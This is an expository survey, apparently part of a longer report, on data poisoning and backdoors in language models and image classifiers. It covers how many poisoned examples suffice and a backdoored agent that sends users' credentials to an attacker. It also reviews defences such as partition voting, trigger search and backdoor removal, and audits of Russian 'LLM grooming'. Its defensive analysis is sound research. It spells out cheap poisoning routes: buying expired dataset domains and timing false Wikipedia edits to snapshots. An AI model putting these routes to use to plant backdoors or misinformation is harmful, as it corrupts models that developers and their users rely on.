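Some poisoning attacks use no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to repeat a falsehood to every user. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced as little as 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, but they scored as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. A health agency that used those benchmarks to choose a model could not have identified the poisoned ones.

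Researchers have produced the same symptom without changing the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, they inserted false biomedical facts by directly altering 1.1 percent of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. If a model is signed, checking the maker's signature would reveal this kind of change, but it would not reveal misinformation in the training data.

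### Number or percentage

Several experiments from 2026 address whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training data. The largest fine-tuning test is *SilentCall*, by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) at the company Armada. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned and clean examples separately. From a chosen year onwards, the backdoored agent sends the user's credentials to the attacker while doing the work the user requested.

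The researchers counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. Backdoors were commonly installed from about 1,000 examples, and the poisoned share of the data did not predict whether one would be. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number is far higher than the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed. Needing more examples would not hinder the attacker the researchers had in mind, who publishes the model and controls all of its training data.

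At the other extreme, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 91 percent from 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples, with input length as the trigger. The table compares these doses.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Stage | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 | Failure |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 | Success at every size |
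| Souly and colleagues | Answers in German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | Over 80 percent |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Attacker's chosen output | Fine-tuning | 90 | About 91 percent |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Sending credentials | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | No backdoor installed |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Sending credentials | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 or more | Installation common |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a downloaded program | Pretraining | 250 | No malicious commands |
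| Hu and colleagues | Running a downloaded program | Pretraining | About 500,000 | 10.5 or 92.7 percent in 32 attempts, depending on the trigger |

An attack's success depends on the learning rate and chance as well as the number of poisoned examples. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested 72 models from one family, each fine-tuned with 50 or 100 poisoned examples at one of two learning rates. All 16 successful attacks used the higher rate. Near the threshold, Pallakonda and colleagues ran the same mixture of data with four random seeds, and the success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

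Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told one copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

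A simple regression may explain this. Suppose a model can attribute the German to the task of continuing number lists, with weight a, or to the name Michael, with weight b. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data shows only that a + b = 1. The model can fit that data by attributing most of the German to the task, in which case little German appears when someone asks about another subject. The clean lists show that the task without the name produces no German, so a = 0 and b = 1, which makes the name a trigger.

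Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier, which is closer to the ship identifier. They put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits and labelled them all as sevens. A classifier trained on these digits misread 9.8 percent of other patched digits as sevens. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, it misread 60.5 percent. If the ally tested the broker's photographs by training a model on those alone, the model might look harmless. The backdoor might appear only once the partners pooled the photographs with the other 980,000 images.

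Clean data can also help the defender. It weakened a different fine-tuning attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), although the defender needs enough clean data he can trust. The effect probably depends on what the clean examples contain. Clarke and colleagues found that backdoors were strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, while unrelated examples weakened the backdoors.

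The percentage of poisoned data does matter if the attacker only wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with different shares of poisoned data and measured how much their perplexity on clean text increased. The increase, Δ, roughly followed Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They did not test a backdoor, and they used larger shares of poison than the backdoor experiments did.

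These findings are compatible. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract a backdoor. General quality depends on all of the text, so clean documents can offset poisoned ones. Misinformation without a trigger probably falls in between, since a false claim about a vaccine can be offset only by whatever accurate text the data contains about that vaccine. For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents is a better measure than their share of the data, but an estimate of how many are needed must also specify the behaviour and the training settings.

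### Whether larger models are easier to poison

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2025) studied poisoning after pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne report that it tested 24 models, and that the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones.

The agent experiment had a similar result. With prose documents and the file-path trigger, the rate of success in 32 attempts rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. All three were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned data, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents can explain the rise.

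This may be why the number of poisoned documents needed to produce gibberish stayed nearly constant. A larger model learns more from each poisoned document, but developers also give it more clean data. If clean data dilutes the poison at all, the two effects could roughly cancel, though perhaps not for every behaviour. In another set of single runs with the rare string, Hu and colleagues gave each size of model its usual amount of data and 50,000 poisoned documents. The success rate was 0.6 percent in the smallest model, 20.8 percent in the middle one and 0.8 percent in the largest. The extra clean data might have diluted the poison in the largest model. The drop might also be chance, because three runs of that model at the full dose had already ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent.

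The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The experiment therefore does not establish that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which is what Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest. A developer who trained on 10 trillion tokens would use about 38 times as much data, and 250 documents would make up 0.0000042 percent of it. The trend so far gives no reason to expect safety at that scale, but none of these experiments pretrained a model near it. Such tests need a lot of computing power. Pretraining a single 4-billion-parameter agent took four and a half days on 16 specialised processors.

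### Getting the documents into the data

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves. A real attacker would first have to place documents where a developer collects data, and then get them past the filters that remove spam, duplicates and low-quality text. The experiments do not measure how often that would work.

The gibberish attack needs the fewest documents but may be the easiest to filter out. Random tokens after a strange phrase look unlike normal writing, so a text-quality filter has a good chance of removing them. The prose that Hu and colleagues used reads like technical documentation, which would be much harder for a filter to detect. But their successful attack used about 2,000 times as many documents as the gibberish attack, and an attacker who has to place half a million documents is more likely to be noticed.

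The ally bought the ship project's 20,000 photographs from a broker and put them straight into the fine-tuning data, with no such filter. Some backdoors in language models have needed fewer than a hundred fine-tuning examples.

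## Proofs and tests of defences against poisoned data

The partners could filter the photographs before training the ship identifier, or inspect the finished model and try to remove any backdoor. They could also change the training so that no small group of photographs can decide the outcome. This gives the firmest protection, because there is a proof of how much poisoned data it withstands.

### A vote among separate models

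Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed splitting the data into many separate parts, training one model on each, and choosing the class that gets the most votes from the models. A hash function assigns each record to a part based only on the record itself, so an attacker cannot move other people's records by adding his own. For images, they added up the pixel values, divided by the number of parts and used the remainder to choose the part.

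Suppose the partners split their million images into 1,000 parts of about 1,000 images each. Shown a new picture, 700 of the resulting models vote "frigate" and 300 vote "trawler". An inserted record lands in exactly one part, so at worst it changes one vote from "frigate" to "trawler", which narrows the margin by two. After 200 harmful insertions the vote would stand at 500 each. The number of insertions that the result is sure to survive is

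ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 700 votes against 300, ρ is 200 or 199, depending on the tie rule. Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered record may land in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only about 100 altered records.

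The partners do not need to know the trigger, the attacker's aim or which records are poisoned. They count the votes of the models they trained, including any trained on poisoned records. If an attacker inserted no more than 199 records, the partners would have got the same answer without them. The answer may still be wrong for some other reason. The proof also requires that training on the same records always gives the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the images and fixed the random seed for each part.

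The 300 photographs that the broker doctored in the earlier example would exceed this limit. The vote would have to be at least 800 to 200 to withstand them. If he had doctored all 20,000, the partners would need at least 40,000 models, each trained on 25 images, and all of them would have to agree. The partners could instead put everything he sold into a single part, where it could affect only one vote. The guarantee would then depend on provenance records that identify all his photographs.

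### The cost of splitting the data

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so accuracy falls as the number of parts rises. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. With 50 parts, the vote was right for 70 percent of test images, and for at least half of all test images it was guaranteed to stay right after up to nine insertions or deletions of training images. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56 percent and the guarantee to five insertions or deletions. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right for only 45 percent of test images, so no guarantee could cover half of them.

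Handwritten digits are easier to learn. With 1,200 models trained on about 50 digits each, accuracy reached 96 percent, and the vote withstood 448 changes for at least half of the test images. The ship images are probably closer to the photographs than to the digits, although each ship model would have about 1,000 images to train on.

The method works much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share what they learn from the unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be split among them. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models trained this way reached 89 percent accuracy, and for at least half of the test images they withstood 392 changed labels. This version might suit the server where forty contractors can overwrite files, if signatures confirm that the images are unchanged. It would not help against the broker, who doctored the images.

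Voting among models trained on separate shares of the data is impractical for large language models. Withstanding the 250 poisoned documents of the gibberish experiment would take at least 500 models, all in agreement. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion training tokens among them would leave 520 million each. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the original. Every question would then have to go to all 500 models. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, and language models asked for a paragraph would probably each write a different one.

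Better ways of dividing the data may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoned data any training method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

The ship project could reduce the loss of accuracy by fine-tuning 1,000 copies of the commercial developer's general model. But all the copies would inherit any backdoor in that model, and the proof would not cover it.

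### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no feasible test can detect certain backdoors. They assumed that some mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, as most of modern cryptography does, and that the attacker is the party who trains the model, such as a company the agency has hired.

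One backdoor method adds a check for a digital signature to a finished classifier. The attacker hides a signature in an input, for instance in pixel changes too faint to see. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. On all other inputs, it behaves as before. A tester who can only submit images and read the answers would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Someone who can examine the model's internals might notice the added check.

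The other method hides the backdoor even from a defender who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a family of training algorithms that first compute random features of the input and then learn how to weight them. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. A signed record of the training data and code would not expose the attacker, because both would be as claimed. The record would also have to show that the random numbers came from a source the attacker did not control.

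Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This rules out a detector that works on every model, but detectors could still find the backdoors attackers usually plant. Their proof for the case where the defender has full access to the model does not cover the deep networks that most agencies would buy.

### What a supplier of data can hide

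An attacker who only supplies data has less power than one who trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors whose rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If an attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker cannot have planted it that way.

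Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one particular position was 512 or more. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. Neither side's models did better than guessing under this rule. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

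The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, but getting them is usually the hard part. Kaneko tried to obtain them with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for inputs that set off a backdoor, and told it the exact output to look for. Each trigger consisted of one or more strings that all had to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, he needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

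This proof covers a broker who mislabels ordinary photographs, but not one who adjusts the photographs to fit a secret rule, nor a developer who controls the weights or the random numbers. An agency therefore has more reason to worry about what the developer of its general model could hide than about what a broker of labelled photographs could hide.

### Filtering the data before training

In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) group defences by when they act. Filters remove suspicious records before training, so whoever uses them must have the data. Defences that act after training usually need the model's weights and a small set of clean examples.

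A common kind of filter trains a preliminary model on the suspect data and examines its internal response to each record. If 300 pictures of frigates carry a hidden patch and the label "trawler", the model may respond to them differently than to real trawlers. The filter then removes the records that produce the different response. This works only if the poison is distinctive, and it may not be. Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to train a model to tend to answer in German, and the lists contained no German that a filter could detect.

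Filters also discard good data. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of doctored photographs and rejects 1 percent of sound ones. Applied to the million images, it would remove 270 of the 300 doctored photographs and about 10,000 sound ones. The 30 that remain might still be enough for a backdoor, but the 700 to 300 vote can withstand many more than that, so a mediocre filter could be worth having if the partners also use voting. The filter would have to assess each record separately, because otherwise the attacker's records could influence which sound ones it removed.

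### Searching a finished model for a trigger

An agency that buys a finished model usually has no training data to filter, so it has to examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop detectors for poisoned models. In its public contests, teams received models labelled as clean or poisoned, used them to tune their detectors, and then classified models they had not seen. A real buyer has no labelled collection of an adversary's models, and a detector tuned on the organisers' backdoors may do worse on other kinds.

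*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for a defender to recover the triggers of backdoored models. The defender has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data, does not know the trigger and has no clean version of the model for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models for the tests, in six sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

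A simple search did best at finding the planted trigger. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In some of the misses, the model had barely learned the backdoor. Three more sophisticated methods, which use the model's gradients to construct an input, never found the trigger.

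This test was easier than a real search because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate in the position the trigger had occupied in training. Testing 24,000 tokens takes 3.6 million prompts per model. Those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so the same search for a two-token phrase would take about 86 billion prompts. An image classifier has no vocabulary to search.

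False alarms came mostly from jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training even though nobody planted them. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the median non-trigger candidate produced harmful answers 53 percent of the time. In a safety classifier built on a 4-billion-parameter model, 97 percent of random candidates changed the verdict from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another case, the trigger ranked 345th among the candidates.

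Hughes and colleagues examined the weights to separate triggers from jailbreaks. They computed the mixed second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where B measures how strongly the model's tendency to refuse is active, θ is the weights and x is the input. This matrix describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. A planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so the matrix's largest singular value, a measure of its overall strength, should fall. Keeping only candidates that reduced this value to 80 percent or less of normal removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all triggers. However, their method description sets the limit at 70 percent, so the 80 percent may partly reflect the models they tested.

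Triggers based on meaning were sometimes easier to find. A backdoor trained on various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 percent of attempts, so a search could find it without guessing the exact words. Another backdoor, which made models speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned, had no special trigger word, and a defender would have to suspect that Musk was the target before testing for it.

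Some scanners recover triggers by extracting fragments of memorised training data from a model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues published one for language models in 2026. According to Hughes and colleagues, this scanner assumes that the attacker put one fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt, and does not extend to triggers that vary in position.

### Comparing a model with its original

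Poisoning is easier to detect if the defender also has the model as it was before fine-tuning. *Localize-and-Detect* compares the two models to detect poisoning that affects a whole task and needs no trigger, such as an attack that inserts the word "Guatemala" into short verses. The auditor must be able to query both models and see their next-token probabilities, but doesn't need their weights.

The auditor first looks for the tasks that fine-tuning changed most, by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and comparing their probabilities at each position. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is ½Σp ln(p/m) + ½Σq ln(q/m), which is zero when the models agree. The auditor then examines the three tasks, out of a list of 141, with the largest average difference. For this closer check, the auditor collects 90 responses from each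 model and looks for wording that appears in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses and never in the original's.

In the main test, the method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned models. Many of the attacks had barely worked. The method caught 45 of the 53 that put the planted content into at least 60 percent of responses. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to use the words "make sure" when it summarised dialogues.

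These results depended heavily on the information the auditor used. In a separate test where the auditor knew the target task but ignored the original model's responses, the method caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones. When the list of tasks left out the one under attack, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Ordinary fine-tuning can also obscure the attack. With clean training examples from 20 tasks, the method caught 8 of 12 poisoned models, but with examples from 40 or 100 tasks it caught at most two.

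The comparison also can't reveal poison that both models share. If the commercial developer's general model already put "Guatemala" in its verses, the word would appear in both models' responses, and the check wouldn't flag it.

### Removing a backdoor

Removing backdoors might make detecting them unnecessary if removal were reliable and took few enough resources to use on every model. The obvious method, further training on clean data, erased some of the backdoors in the earlier experiments but left the one that runs commands almost intact.

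*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) trains the suspect model on new, harmless data, then makes it unlearn that data by pushing its internal representations of that data in the opposite direction. This appears to remove the old backdoor too. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from 93–99 percent to about 1 percent, while seven existing methods left it at 13–60 percent. The models also became slightly worse at predicting simple stories, with perplexity rising from 5.5–5.8 to 6.1–7.3.

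Rachapudi and colleagues call the method "knowledge-free" because it requires no information about the trigger or the attacker's aim, but it does require benign training data to remove a backdoor and a clean model to detect one. The detection step trains both the suspect model and the clean model on a new backdoor and checks whether the suspect one starts with a lower loss (its error on the training examples), on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. They showed this on a model with 1 billion parameters, for different numbers of existing backdoors, but gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate. A clean model might also start with a lower loss if it had seen similar data.

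The researchers could measure the fall to 1 percent because they had planted the triggers themselves. An agency that has bought a suspect model and doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the treatment worked.

Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of the model instead, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a smaller part of the network than general ability does. Removing half of the attention heads, components that relate the words of a text to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors against refusal from about 21 to 10 percent. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. The approach failed on backdoors that made the model's tone negative. Removing 90 percent of the network made those backdoors fire more often and reduced general knowledge to the level of guessing.

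The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the poisoned records. This is possible only if someone can identify those records and the agency has the training data, so the ship partners can do it for their own million images but not for the general model they bought.

### What a buyer can check

The table sets out what the defender had in each detection test.

| Test | What the defender had | Result on poisoned models | False alarms |
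|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko, easy rule | The base model and labelled triggers | Recovered the rule with 85 to 93 percent accuracy | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Hughes and colleagues, token search | Weights, the behaviour to look for, and a list that included the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Frequent in models that are easy to jailbreak |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | The original model and a list that included the target task | 56 of 108 correct, including 45 of 53 successful attacks | 1 of 30 clean models |
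| Rachapudi and colleagues, detection step | A clean model for comparison | Lower starting loss | No rate given |

The figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the defenders started with different knowledge and faced different attacks. They do indicate what access an agency should ask for when it buys a model. If the agency can only query the model, it can test for behaviour it already fears, on inputs it thinks to try. If it has the weights, it can also run a token search and examine the model's internals. If it also has the model from before fine-tuning, it can look for what fine-tuning added without having to guess what that is.

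The agency would need to investigate an alarm before rejecting the model. Suppose 1 in 100 models on offer carried a successful attack of the kind in *Localize-and-Detect*, and the method caught 85 percent of them while flagging 3.3 percent of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 8 poisoned and 33 clean ones, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. A model that passed would be less likely to carry that kind of attack, but passing would be little evidence against a trigger or an attack on a task missing from the list.

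General ability tests also provide some evidence, but less than they seem to. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors shifted scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 10 percent, and they suggest monitoring such scores. However, they measured the shift against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and a buyer is unlikely to have such a model.

The original model is therefore worth asking for, but the agency should get it from the company that first published it and check that company's signature. A dishonest seller could supply an "original" that contained the same backdoor, and comparing the two models would not reveal it.

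## Measurements of poisoned web data and of public chatbots

To poison a commercial developer's model, an outsider would usually have to get false data into its training set through the public web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how hard that would be and found two cheap ways to do it. There is much less evidence about what real attackers have done. Most of it comes from audits of public chatbots, in which people ask about known falsehoods and count the answers that repeat them.

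### Buying expired domains

Many large picture datasets contain web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion addresses with captions. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing them could raise copyright and privacy problems, so each developer downloads them from the original websites. A developer may therefore get different pictures from the ones the dataset's maker saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

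An attacker can replace pictures without breaking into a website. A domain name is in effect rented, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can register it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the list, but he can choose domains by caption. If an expired domain once hosted pictures of frigates, he can buy it and put a picture of a trawler at each address.

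At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million pictures, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05 percent for $1,000. Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. In one from 2010, 6.5 percent of the pictures were on expired domains, compared with 0.7 percent for LAION-400M. New lists are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of it for under $1,000.

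An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if developers still download from it. The team bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's pictures on those domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of the address's requests there. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they served only an error message.

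To test such an attack, researchers trained an image model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, they took 1,000 pictures whose captions contained the label and replaced them with one unrelated picture. The model gave the unrelated picture the false label in six of the ten cases. A similar swap made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe in about nine cases out of ten. Each set of 1,000 pictures was 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and $1,000 would have bought the domains needed to replace the pictures for all ten labels. The commercial developer in the ship project may well have trained its general model on a similar list of web links.

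### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Models trained on Wikipedia can learn from vandalism even though editors usually undo it within minutes. The site forbids crawlers and instead publishes snapshots of all its articles. A snapshot keeps each article as it was when copied, even if an editor corrects it a minute later. In front-running poisoning, an attacker predicts when an article will be copied and makes a false edit just before then.

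The prediction was easy when Carlini and colleagues studied it. Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, went through the articles largely in order of their ID numbers, and published the progress of the job. If t₀ is the time at which a snapshot starts, the copying time of article i is roughly

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

The part in brackets is how long the previous snapshot took to reach that article. Allowing for errors in the estimate, an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copying time. Roughly 32 percent of the edits that editors later undid had stayed up for longer than that.

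From these figures, the team estimated that at least 6.5 percent of false edits would reach the snapshot if the attacker timed them as well as possible. For each article, they calculated the chance that an edit would survive until the latest plausible copying time. They counted that chance as zero if the edit might come after the earliest plausible copying time. They used only the public edit history and changed no articles.

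The 6.5 percent figure is more useful as the odds of success for an attacker who targets a few Wikipedia articles than as the share of the site he could corrupt at once. He could not corrupt that much at once, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses. If he fails with a few articles, he can try again at the next snapshot.

Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones, so this vulnerability matters to allied governments that want models in their own languages.

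### The fixes and their limits

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a hash of each picture along with its address. The developer's software then discards any picture whose hash does not match. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the team added an option to check hashes to the download tool that had made about three quarters of the logged requests.

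The check excludes more than 60 percent of the pictures still available from Conceptual Captions 3M. The dataset listed 3.3 million pictures in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. The other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons in nearly every case, such as resizing by a website. LAION made the hashes optional because of such losses, and three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had none.

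The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. Both are right, but the team's point matters more to a developer who has already trained on one of those datasets.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia's snapshots copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, this would protect about 90 percent of articles from malicious edits timed to the snapshot. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the team reports no change to the snapshots.

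Hashes cannot protect a fresh crawl of the web, because a crawler that visits a page for the first time has no trusted earlier copy to compare it with. Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages that many developers use, has this problem. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust a picture and its caption only if many different websites carry them, but an attacker could respond by running many websites.

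### The Pravda network

The pro-Russian Pravda network runs hundreds of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network had 150 domains and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* gives a later count of 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025.

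Few people read the articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, therefore suspects that the articles are meant for search engines and the crawlers that collect training data. It calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, goes further and claims that AI systems have incorporated all 3.6 million articles into their outputs. Its own audit found links to 92 different articles and did not measure whether the rest had been incorporated.

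### Why two audits got such different results

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, such as that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. It presented each claim as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the claim, 48 percent refuted it and 18 percent did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12 percent, linked to false stories on the network.

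In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test in April 2025, a month after NewsGuard published. They gave four chatbots 13 English prompts, submitting each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) referred to the network's sites, and only four of those used a site to support the claim.

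The two audits differ much less on how often chatbots cited the network than on how often they repeated its claims. This suggests that the prompts and scoring explain much of the gap. NewsGuard posed as a bad actor in a third of its prompts, sometimes including instructions meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. It also counted answers as misinformation if they repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots and included three claims that major media had already debunked, which chatbots tend to get right.

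Critics accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. That seems only partly fair, because NewsGuard's rules count an answer as a debunk if it labels the claim as misinformation. Their stronger complaint is that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so nobody else can repeat the audit.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the citations to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable text. Of the 34 references to the network, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts that matched obscure Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Prompts about the widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts.

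That argument is doubtful. False text has the most influence where little accurate text competes with it, in training as well as in search, so successful grooming would also show up mainly on obscure subjects. A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing an event that no reliable outlet has reason to cover. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create voids on purpose. Their results are fairly good evidence that these chatbots seldom endorsed the network's claims, but little evidence about whether anyone was trying to make them do so.

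### The audits of 2026

In January 2026 NewsGuard tested five claims from the Pravda network and found that chatbots repeated them as true in half of the cases, according to Pplware. Five claims are very few, and another five might have given a different figure, so the rise from 33 to 50 percent may not mean that chatbots got worse. In the same month, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), using ten false claims from the news in general. The chatbots repeated more than 28 percent of them.

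The highest figures come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). The organisation built all its questions from known data voids and put them to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and about 70 percent of them repeated the claim, including answers that named the source and warned the reader. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 34 percent of all 128. Claude did so in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 percent of all 128.

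InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a larger audit by the British think tank Demos, which analysed 3,000 answers from five models. The audit concerned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian body under EU sanctions, rather than Pravda. About one answer in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31 percent used them without naming their source, and 52 percent refuted them.

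Results also vary with the language of the question. Euronews (2026) reported that Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, asked six chatbots about seven Russian narratives, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. According to 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 supported Russian propaganda in 29 percent of its Russian answers and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. With seven questions per language, 29 percent is two answers.

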